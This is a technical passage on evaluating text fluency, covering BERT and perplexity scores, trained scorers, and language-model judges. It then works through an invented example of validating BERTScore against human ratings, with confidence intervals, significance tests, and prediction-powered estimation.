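The grammar component uses BERT in two ways. First, it hides each word of a sentence in turn and takes the log-probability that BERT gives to the hidden word. The sum of these is the likelihood score *l*. Second, a copy of BERT trained on 10,657 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical gives an acceptability score *g*. For a text of *n* sentences, the component is

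$$y_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(l_i + g_i)$$

According to Zhu and Bhat, the likelihood score catches the unfinished sentence "Mr Erik Meldik said the", while the acceptability score catches "Orellana shown red card for throwing grass at Sergio Busquets".

The next table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of single texts. Zhu and Bhat did not test BERTScore, but MoverScore is closely related to it. SUM-QE is a reference-free model trained on human ratings of summaries from 2006 and 2007.

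| Texts | Quality rated | GRUEN | SUM-QE | MoverScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Grammar | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Compressed texts | Grammar | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Simplified sentences | Grammar | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Dialogue (three collections) | Naturalness | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

GRUEN did best in every row, but it had almost no lead on the simplified sentences. Each of those sentences came with eight references, which helps metrics such as MoverScore. The figures are for the whole GRUEN score, although the grammar component accounted for most of the correlation with grammar on the news summaries. All the texts came from systems built by 2020, whose output contained errors that current models rarely make.

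### When nonsense is probable

Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, which is not the same as fluent. He and colleagues collected the most frequent four-word sequences in a set of Wikipedia articles and strung them together at random into texts of 256 tokens. The results were meaningless, but GPT-2 gave them much lower perplexity than real paragraphs:

| Text | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|
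| Real Wikipedia paragraphs | 25.6 |
| Random strings of the 100 most frequent sequences | 18.2 |
| Random strings of the 50 most frequent sequences | 11.6 |
| Random strings of the 10 most frequent sequences | 4.5 |

The last words of a common sequence are easy to predict from the first ones, and this outweighs the difficulty of predicting how the next sequence begins. A version of perplexity based on RoBERTa, which predicts each word from both sides, had the same problem with the top 10 and top 50 sequences but not with the top 100. The test did not include SLOR, which might reduce the problem because it gives less credit for common words, and frequent sequences consist largely of these.

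Both versions of perplexity also failed the repetition test, which BERTScore passed. They failed because a phrase becomes highly predictable once it has occurred several times. He et al. recommend also measuring how often a text repeats its own four-word sequences.

Perplexity can also favour text from a related model. In one experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 to continue Wikipedia articles, then scored the output with the original versions. GPT-2 small gave text from its own fine-tuned version a perplexity of 21.1, and text from each of the two larger ones 24.4. GPT-2 medium also gave its own fine-tuned version the lowest perplexity. OPT-2.7b, which is from another model family, ranked the systems by size, with 24.2 for the smallest and 17.2 for the largest. Nobody rated these texts, so the evidence of bias rests on the usual assumption that larger models write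 better. Still, researchers who compare systems by perplexity should avoid scoring them with a model that one of the systems was built on.

Despite these failures, perplexity can still be useful for ordinary text. Unlike the popular translation metrics, it favoured the more fluent system in most discordant pairs of translation systems. But it is a poor target for optimisation, because a system can lower its perplexity by becoming repetitive and predictable.

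### Models trained to recognise fluent text

A model can also learn fluency from pairs of texts in which one is known to be better. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, built such a scorer for Norwegian. Some of their pairs consisted of a language learner's sentence and its corrected version, which teach the model about grammar. Others consisted of a sentence by a native writer and the same sentence after machine translation into English and back, which teach it about unnatural wording. If $r(x)$ is the score of a text, $x_w$ the better text and $x_l$ the worse one, training minimises

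$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w) - r(x_l)\big)$$

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the better text gets a much higher score.

To test the scorer, five native speakers compared three language models' responses to 100 prompts. When they agreed that one response was more fluent, the scorer chose the same one 85.5% of the time. Excluding ties, individual speakers matched the consensus 83.2% of the time.

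This doesn't mean the scorer can replace native speakers. One of the three models was far less fluent than the others and lost about 90% of its comparisons, so many of the pairs were easy to judge. Going by the published win rates, a program that ignored the text and always chose the model with the better overall record would have been right about 86% of the time. The scorer does rank the three models correctly, which is what Samuel and colleagues mainly use it for. A harder test would be to choose between two responses from the same model.

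Trained scorers may also work less well on kinds of text they weren't trained on. SUM-QE, trained on summaries, nearly matched GRUEN on news summaries but did much worse than GRUEN on dialogue.

Any scorer that is given only the candidate will also give high scores to fluent text that has nothing to do with the task. UniEval, for example, scores a summary using a trained model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. He et al. replaced the summaries with "Answer: Yes, this is a really good summary." This sentence got a fluency score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for real summaries. They present this as a loophole, and it is one for UniEval's relevance score, which also rose, but the high fluency score is arguably correct because the sentence is good English.

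### Language-model judges

Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to rate fluency using several definitions, and the wording made little difference to the scores. The shortest definition was that fluency measures whether the text is fluent, while a more detailed one listed faults such as misspellings, tense errors and missing words.

The format of the answer mattered somewhat more. On the SummEval news summaries, GPT-3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with expert fluency ratings when it gave only a score, and 0.41 when it wrote an analysis first. BERTScore's correlation on the same collection was 0.17, so even this early judge tracked the fluency ratings more closely, and it did so without a reference. The comparison is approximate because the GPT-3.5 and BERTScore figures come from different papers, which may have combined the ratings differently.

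A higher correlation with fluency ratings doesn't prove that the judge was responding to fluency. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities correlated with one another much more strongly than the experts' did. They then damaged 1,000 texts in 18 ways, including the changes to the Josh and Brian summary, and measured how far GPT-3.5's fluency score fell:

| Damage | Should it affect fluency? | Fall in fluency score |
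|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Yes | 0.20 |
| Clumsy passives | Yes | 0.48 |
| Wrong verb forms | Yes | 2.43 |
| Spelling mistakes | Yes | 3.27 |
| Negated statement | No | 0.25 |
| Wrong people or things | No | 1.97 |
| Facts that contradict the source | No | 2.80 |

Contradicting the source in perfect English lowered the fluency score more than wrong verb forms or clumsy passives did, although those are real fluency problems. Repetition had almost no effect on the score, but human annotators often overlooked it too.

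GPT-4 penalised relevant damage more reliably but was worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Instructing the judge to consider only the given criterion improved results slightly and inconsistently. A simple precaution is to give the judge only the candidate, so that it can't check for contradictions with the source. It could still penalise false statements that it can recognise without the source.

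### How well do judges agree with people?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, but later evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues collected comparisons of language-model judges with human raters from a sample of 70 papers. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but about 0.4 or lower for fluency, with large differences between papers. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge checked it against human ratings.

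The worst recent result comes from Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. They had two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate SummEval summaries, leaving out the source article when the models rated fluency. They measured agreement with experts by Krippendorff's *α*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For fluency, *α* was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 for the other three qualities.

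A negative *α* does not necessarily mean that the judges ranked the summaries in the wrong order, because *α*, unlike a correlation, also falls if one rater is consistently stricter. Suppose experts give four summaries 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 3 and 2. The Pearson correlation is 1, but *α* (in the version for evenly spaced scales) is −0.47.

The judge's strictness could well have contributed to the disagreement. The prompt required text without formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case. A judge that followed the instructions would mark them all down, while the experts mostly gave high scores. Crowd workers' fluency ratings also had a negative *α* with the experts' (−0.39), so the problem is not unique to language models.

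Haldar and colleagues also found that the models contained more information about fluency than their scores showed. They recorded the numbers inside each model just before it gave its score, and trained a simple statistical model to predict the expert rating from them. On summaries held back from training, *α* rose to 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. Adjusting the judges' own scores with the same expert ratings helped less, so strict scoring explained only part of their disagreement with the experts. The held-back summaries came from the same 16 systems as the training examples, so the method may have worked partly by recognising each system's style.

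Agreement can be much higher when people and the judge follow the same instructions. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), a paper on changing facts stored in language models, human raters scored 100 outputs with the judge's rubric. Their fluency scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the judge's. The average score was 4.34 for the judge and 4.39 for people. Since those averages are high and Pearson exceeds Spearman, a few badly broken outputs may account for much of the correlation.

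*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which tests ways of steering what a model writes, also reports sufficient agreement on fluency between its language-model judge and human raters. The raters were the researchers themselves, who scored 1,200 texts using the judge's instructions. Sharing instructions makes it easier to see whether the judge applies a definition of fluency as people do, but it doesn't show that the judge would agree with readers who have their own idea of fluency.

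### Judges in other languages

A judge may be less reliable in a language that was rare in its training data. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, 2026) compared judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The Spearman correlations were between 0.33 and 0.46 for grammar and coherence, but 0.16 for a separate rating of language correctness, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). That correlation and *p*-value imply a sample of roughly 100 texts, so the true correlation for correctness could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.35. Arabov and Khaybullina conclude that evaluation by native speakers is still necessary.

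*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews similar problems elsewhere. In one study it covers, a language-model judge's scores for summaries of legal rulings correlated with lawyers' ratings at 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete points, such as the legal articles cited, but at only 0.07 on clarity and coherence.

Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, tested whether a judge can rate style separately from meaning. They had four systems translate 80 excerpts from English telephone conversations, full of hesitations and false starts, into eight languages. People and GPT-5.2 then rated the translations for meaning and for style. "Style" meant how well the translation preserved the speaker's hesitations, so a smooth, fluent translation would get a low score. The study therefore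 tests whether judges are sensitive to how someone speaks, not whether they can rate fluency in the usual sense.

The table gives Kendall correlations with the human ratings, comparing translations of the same excerpt.

| Metric | Uses a reference | Style | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 judge | No | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.2 judge | Yes | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| COMET-Kiwi | No | 0.27 | 0.33 |

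For style, the judge was hardly better than chrF, which only counts matching character sequences and gives a single score for both qualities. The references deliberately included the hesitations, so chrF rewarded translations that kept them. Seeing the reference also helped the judge, probably because it showed how to render each hesitation. Ordinary fluency doesn't require the candidate to imitate anything, so a reference may be less useful for judging it.

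## How should one test a metric against human fluency ratings on new data?

Published correlations between BERTScore and fluency ratings of single texts range from almost zero to 0.64, so anyone who wants to rely on the metric should test it on their own texts. In this section's invented example, a company translates customers' emails from German into English with system A and is considering a newer system, B. It has 100 emails, a reference translation of each, and three raters.

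### Start with the decision

Once people have rated both systems' translations of the 100 emails, the company knows which system is more fluent on them. A metric is useful only for texts that nobody will rate, such as next month's emails. The company should write down what it wants the metric for, because each use needs a different test.

| Intended use | What to test |
|---|---|
| Find out which of two systems is more fluent on further texts | Whether score differences between two outputs for the same input follow the differences in ratings |
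| Pick out single texts for a person to check | How many of the disfluent texts fall below a fixed score |
| Rank many systems | Pairwise accuracy, on as many systems as possible |
| Replace one of the raters | The alternative annotator test, described below |
| Reduce the number of ratings | The squared correlation between score differences and rating differences |

The company chooses the first use. It should also decide in advance what result would be good enough, for example a correlation whose 95% interval lies entirely above 0.5. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

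### Sample the texts that matter

The test should use output from systems A and B themselves. Older or weaker systems make errors that current ones rarely make, and a metric that detects those errors may not help choose between two good systems. Agrawal and Farinhas (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found that metrics often overestimated or underestimated the quality of translations in which human annotators had marked no errors.

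The company should draw the emails at random from its real traffic and keep the awkward ones. If a random sample might contain too few long emails or complaints, the company can sample each kind separately. Shimorina did this for database descriptions, aiming for three inputs for every combination of 15 topics and five input sizes.

Both systems should translate the same emails, because each email's difficulty then affects both ratings and largely cancels out when they are compared. Gao and colleagues calculated that giving the two systems different inputs increased the variance of the estimated quality difference by 16% to 181% on average in six WMT data sets.

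The correlation should exclude the reference translations, because the metric would compare each one with itself and give it a perfect score. Shimorina excluded them for this reason.

### Rate fluency first

Raters should judge the fluency of every translation before they see any references. Someone who knows what a garbled sentence is supposed to mean may find it easier to read. Markle and colleagues used this order and a separate survey for each quality. Their fluency instructions asked about grammar, spelling, punctuation, conventional use of terms and whether a native speaker could understand the text. The four levels were:

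1. Nonsense: not understandable.
2. Poor: many or serious mistakes that make the text hard to understand.
3. Good: few or minor mistakes.
4. Flawless: perfectly formed English.

For adequacy, raters saw the reference and judged how much of its meaning the text conveyed, ignoring grammar and spelling. Some sentences were transcripts of speech, so raters were instructed not to penalise the dots and dashes that marked pauses. The company would need similar rules for greetings, order numbers and names.

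Markle and colleagues also had people rate the reference sentences, which averaged 3.35 out of 4 for fluency in English and 3.27 in Chinese. The company's references may be imperfect too, so they are worth including, unlabelled, in the fluency survey.

The two translations of an email should not appear next to each other, because one can reveal what the other means. Raters should not know which system produced which text. With two systems, 100 emails, three raters and two qualities, the company needs 1,200 ratings, plus 300 if it includes the references in the fluency survey.

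### Report how well the raters agree

Researchers should report agreement between raters separately for each quality, because it limits how highly even a perfect metric could correlate with the ratings. In Markle and colleagues' data, the average correlation between two raters was 0.72 for fluency and 0.78 for adequacy in English, but 0.55 and 0.64 in Chinese.

In this example, the company needs to know how well raters agree on the *difference* between the two translations of an email. That agreement can be much lower than agreement on single texts, because the difference between two ratings contains the noise of both, while the true difference between two good translations may be small. If raters hardly agree on the differences, the company can't tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor metric or from noisy ratings. A pilot with 20 emails would reveal this problem before the company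 pays for all the ratings.

### Fix the metric and the statistic

Before looking at the ratings, the company should choose one version of BERTScore and record its model, layer, rescaling, weighting and software versions. It should then score all the texts with that version rather than copy scores from elsewhere. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that recent papers tended to copy metric scores from earlier work without confirming that the scores were comparable or that the data were the same.

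Trying many metrics and reporting only the best one also inflates the result. If the company tested 20 metrics unrelated to each other or to fluency on 100 emails, the best would on average reach a correlation of about 0.19 with the human ratings by chance. Different versions of BERTScore resemble one another, so chance would inflate the best result less, but the company should still choose between them on emails that it doesn't use for the final test.

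The statistic has to fit the decision being made. If a company is choosing between two systems, a system-level correlation is useless, because two points always lie on a straight line and give a correlation of 1 or −1. The company could check whether the system with the higher average BERTScore also has the higher average human rating, but a metric that picked a system at random would agree with the raters half the time.

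The company therefore subtracts system A's rating from system B's for each email, does the same with the BERTScores, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the 100 pairs of differences. Suppose the correlation is 0.30.

This correlation does not show whether BERTScore is biased towards one of the systems. If the metric scored every translation by system A 0.05 too high, the correlation would stay the same, but the wrong system might come out ahead. The company should therefore compare the average differences too. Suppose raters put B ahead by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and B's average BERTScore is 0.010 higher. Suppose also that, on a straight line fitted to the 100 differences, each extra 0.010 in BERTScore corresponds to 0.10 rating points. BERTScore accounts for half of B's lead, and the other half could be chance or an advantage that BERTScore doesn't detect.

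Because the raters also judged adequacy, the company can calculate a partial correlation that holds adequacy constant. It can also look separately at emails where one translation is more fluent and the other more adequate.

### Cross fluency with meaning

The correlation does not show which properties of a text affect BERTScore. To find out, the company can vary fluency and meaning separately. It takes 40 translations that the raters found fluent and accurate, and makes three damaged copies of each. For the reference "We will refund the full amount by Friday", the four versions might be those below. The numbers are averages over all 40 sets, and the BERTScores are rescaled.

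| Version | Example | BERTScore | Human fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | We will pay back the full amount by Friday. | 0.62 | 4.7 |
| Fluency damaged | We will paying back the full amount by Friday. | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| Meaning damaged | We will pay back half the amount by Friday. | 0.55 | 4.6 |
| Both damaged | We will paying back half the amount by Friday. | 0.50 | 2.8 |

The intact version must differ from the reference, or it would score 1 automatically.

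Damaging fluency lowers BERTScore by 0.04 when the meaning is intact (0.62 − 0.58) and by 0.05 when the meaning is damaged (0.55 − 0.50), an average of 0.045. Damaging the meaning lowers it by 0.07 when fluency is intact and by 0.08 when fluency is damaged, an average of 0.075. BERTScore therefore responds to both kinds of damage, but more to damaged meaning. The raters' fluency scores fall by 1.8 points for damaged fluency and by only 0.1 for damaged meaning, so the raters did distinguish the two qualities.

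The comparison between 0.045 and 0.075 depends on which errors the company chose. Halving a refund is a serious mistake, and a milder change of meaning might have less effect than the wrong verb form. To make the results relevant, the company should imitate errors that systems A and B make.

A fifth version should be fluent, accurate and worded quite differently, such as "By Friday, you'll have all your money back." If its average BERTScore is 0.45, harmless rewording lowers the score more than either kind of damage does.

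These artificial texts should not go into the main correlation, where the badly damaged ones would act as outliers.

### Add a baseline that cannot see the reference

The candidate-only metric of Perrella and colleagues is a suitable baseline. It is one of their "sentinel" metrics, which they designed to expose faults in how researchers test metrics. They fine-tuned a multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to predict human scores from earlier WMT competitions without showing it the source or the reference. In the 2023 competition's segment-level ranking for overall quality, the metric averaged 0.626 over six tests, slightly above COMET's 0.622 and well above BERTScore's 0.582.

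This metric is a serious alternative to BERTScore for studying fluency. If it tracks the raters' fluency scores as well as BERTScore does, the company has no reason to pay for reference translations just to measure fluency. Perrella and colleagues have published the trained model, so the comparison takes little work. However, the model was trained on scores for overall quality, so one trained on fluency ratings might do better.

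A second baseline uses only the reference, so it gives both translations of an email the same score. In the 2024 English–German data, Dilanni and Deutsch report a correlation of 0.246 for this baseline when they pooled all translations, but exactly 0 when they compared only translations of the same input. If the company finds any correlation for this baseline when comparing translations of the same email, there is a mistake in the analysis.

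Text length is an even simpler baseline. Perrella and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored Chinese–English translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although raters considered many of them perfect or nearly perfect. If one system writes longer emails than the other, a metric with this bias could rank the wrong one higher.

Together, the main test and the controls allow these conclusions:

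| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| BERTScore follows rating differences better than the candidate-only baseline | The reference adds useful information, though some of it may concern adequacy |
| The candidate-only baseline does at least as well | The company can measure fluency without references |
| BERTScore correlates with ratings only when all translations are pooled | It responds mainly to differences between emails |
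| Damaged meaning lowers the score and damaged fluency doesn't | Its correlation with fluency ratings probably comes from adequacy |
| Damaged fluency lowers the score, but rewording lowers it more | It detects errors only when the wording is close to the reference |

### How precise is the correlation?

With 100 emails, the company's correlation of 0.30 is only a rough estimate. The usual way to calculate an interval is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation *r* to a scale on which its random error is roughly normal:

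$$z = \frac{1}{2} \ln\frac{1 + r}{1 - r} = \frac{1}{2} \ln\frac{1.30}{0.70} = 0.310$$

The standard error of *z* depends only on the number of independent observations *n*:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{97}} = 0.102$$

The 95% interval for *z* is 0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.102, or 0.11 to 0.51. Converting both ends back with

$$r = \frac{e^{2z} - 1}{e^{2z} + 1}$$

gives an interval for the correlation of 0.11 to 0.47. BERTScore could be nearly useless for these emails or moderately informative. With 400 emails, the standard error is 0.050 and the interval is 0.21 to 0.39. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many emails.

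The formula assumes independent observations, but two translations of the same email share its topic, difficulty and reference. If the company pooled its 200 translations and entered *n* = 200, it would get a narrower interval of 0.17 to 0.42. In the extreme case, where both systems produce the same sentence for every email, the 200 rows contain only 100 different observations, each listed twice, and the correct interval is still 0.11 to 0.47. Real translations are less alike, so the correct interval is usually between these two intervals in width. The 100 differences avoid this problem because each email contributes only one. Ratings of the same text by different raters are not independent either, so the company should average them first.

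Fisher's formula also assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when most fluency ratings are 4 or 5. **Bootstrap resampling** avoids this assumption. The company draws 100 emails at random from its 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both translations of an email and all their scores together, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

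Resampling emails shows how much the result might change with other emails and the same two systems. To generalise to other systems, a researcher has to resample both the systems and the inputs each time. The company can't do this meaningfully, since half of the random draws from two systems would contain the same system twice. Its result applies only to A and B, so the company should repeat the test after a major update to either one.

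### Is one metric better than another?

If the candidate-only baseline correlates at 0.45 with the rating differences and BERTScore at 0.30, the company can't judge the gap by checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap. Both correlations use the same emails and ratings, so an unusual sample tends to affect them together.

The Williams test takes this into account. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two metrics' correlations with the ratings, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the metrics, then

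$$t = (r_1 - r_2) \sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1 + r_{12})}{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3} + \frac{(r_1 + r_2)^2}{4}(1 - r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K = 1 - r_1^2 - r_2^2 - r_{12}^2 + 2\, r_1 r_2 r_{12}$$

The result follows a *t* distribution with *n* − 3 degrees of freedom. If the metrics correlate with each other at 0.5, *t* is 1.65 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.10, so 100 emails are too few to show that the baseline is better. With the same correlations and 400 emails, *t* would be 3.34 and the p-value below 0.001.

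Small differences are easier to detect between similar metrics. If the two metrics correlated at 0.9, *t* would be 3.84 with only 100 emails, because most of the random variation would affect both in the same way.

The Williams test also assumes independent, roughly normal data. A permutation test, like the one behind soft pairwise accuracy, is a good alternative when the data aren't normal. The researcher puts both metrics on a common scale, repeatedly swaps their scores on randomly chosen inputs, and counts how often the gap between the correlations is at least as large as the observed gap. Gao and colleagues use this method to compare metrics. Perrella and colleagues use a variant called PERM-BOTH, which accounts for variation between systems as well as between inputs.

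### Can a metric replace a rater?

A correlation with human ratings can't show whether a language-model judge is good enough to replace a human rater, because there is no agreed value it must reach and people don't agree perfectly with one another either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the judge directly with each rater.

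The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each text, it measures how far the judge's score and the omitted rater's score are from the remaining raters' scores. Suppose three raters give a translation 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. If we omit the rater who gave it 3, the remaining scores are 4 and 5. The judge's root-mean-square distance from them is 0.71 and the omitted rater's is 1.58, so the judge's score is closer on this text.

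Over 100 texts, one from each email, suppose the judge is at least as close as this rater on 78 and the rater is at least as close as the judge on 70. The two numbers add up to more than 100 because ties count for both. The average difference $\bar{d}$, the rater's share minus the judge's, is 0.70 − 0.78 = −0.08. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences on single texts and *ε* is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend an *ε* of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With *ε* = 0.15 and *s* = 0.72, *t* is −3.19, so the judge beats this rater. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which means two out of three here.

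Because of *ε*, a judge that passes may still be slightly worse than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and find that 50 to 100 texts are usually enough when *ε* is 0.2, but that an *ε* of 0.1 typically requires 100 to 150.

BERTScores are on a different scale from the raters' scores, so the company can't use them directly in this test. Calderon and colleagues suggest a version that replaces all scores with ranks. This version tests whether the metric orders the texts as people do, but not whether it could produce a rating.

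Fluency is a difficult case for the test because most ratings may be at the top of the scale. A judge that always answered 5 would tie with most raters on most texts and could pass. SummEval's consistency ratings were similarly skewed, with 89% of them at 5. Of six models from 2024 or earlier, Mistral did best on consistency because it gave 5 about as often as the experts did. Yet its scores for SummEval as a whole correlated with theirs at only 0.12. The proposed remedy is to give more weight to texts with rarer ratings, so that each level of the scale counts equally. Most of the six models passed the test for coherence and relevance but failed it for fluency.

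The test also requires the same raters to score all the texts, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of texts and three human ratings of each, replaces one of the three with the judge's score, and compares Krippendorff's *α* before and after. By default, the judge may increase disagreement (1 − *α*) by at most 10%. For example, *α* may fall from 0.50 to 0.45. The judge passes if the increase stays within this limit in at least about 95% of the samples.

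In simulations with 100 texts, 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human raters passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human *α* is below 0.2, because even random scores can pass when raters barely agree. They tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best of several prompts. The 47% is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the best prompt after seeing the results gives each model several chances to pass.

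### What to do with a weak metric

With a correlation of 0.30, BERTScore is too weak to be the only basis for choosing between the two systems, but it can still make estimates from the human ratings more precise. If the company has 2,000 more emails with references but without ratings, it can use the prediction-powered evaluation of Gao and colleagues. In this method, the human ratings determine the result, and the metric reduces the random error that comes from which emails happened to be rated.

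Let $\Delta h$ be the difference in human ratings between the two translations of an email, and $\Delta m$ the difference in metric scores. With *L* rated and *U* unrated emails, the estimate of B's true lead is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\text{rated}} \Delta h \; - \; \lambda \left( \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\text{rated}} \Delta m \; - \; \frac{1}{U} \sum_{\text{unrated}} \Delta m \right)$$

The first term is the average of the human differences. The bracket shows whether metric scores happen to favour B more in the rated emails than in the much larger unrated set. The factor *λ* converts metric scores into rating points and determines how strongly to correct for any such difference.

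In the example, raters put B ahead by 0.20 points. B's lead in BERTScore is 0.010 on the rated emails but only 0.006 on the unrated ones, so the rated sample seems to have flattered B a little. With *λ* = 10, the estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = 0.20 - 10 \times (0.010 - 0.006) = 0.16$$

The estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased. If BERTScore scores system A too high, it does so on the rated and unrated emails alike, and the subtraction removes the bias. This works only if both sets are random samples of the same kind of email. If the company had people rate only short emails, the bias might not cancel. The proof also assumes that *λ* is fixed in advance. Gao and colleagues estimate it from the rated texts and acknowledge that this can make the intervals slightly too narrow.

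The best *λ* is the one that minimises the variance of the estimate:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta h, \Delta m)}{(1 + L/U)\,\text{Var}(\Delta m)}$$

With this choice, and with *r* for the correlation between $\Delta h$ and $\Delta m$, the variance falls by the fraction

$$\frac{U}{L + U}\, r^2$$

If the metric is useless, *r* and *λ** are both 0 and the estimate is simply the human average. If unrated texts are plentiful, the fraction is close to *r*², which is also the share of human ratings that the metric saves for the same precision:

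| Correlation of differences | Ratings saved | Rated emails needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 51 |

If the company had only 100 unrated emails, the fall in variance would be half as large.

BERTScore adds little in this example. If the human differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, B's estimated lead from the ratings alone is 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.40. Adding BERTScore changes the estimate to 0.16 and the interval to −0.03 to 0.35, which is about 4% narrower. The correlation could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.47, so BERTScore could reduce the number of human ratings needed by anywhere from 1% to 22%.

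Gao and colleagues checked the method on six sets of WMT translations by repeatedly hiding most of the human scores. The 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on the human scores alone. With few rated texts, the standard significance test gave too many false positives in their simulations, so they propose a permutation test that randomly flips the signs of the differences. This test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. The human scores in these experiments measured overall translation quality, so the gain in precision for fluency could be quite different.

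BERTScore also needs reference translations for the unrated emails. Writing 2,000 references to save nine fluency ratings per rater and system would make no sense, so the method is worthwhile with BERTScore only if the references already exist. A reference-free metric doesn't need them, and in this example the candidate-only baseline, which has a correlation of 0.45, would also save more ratings, about 20%.
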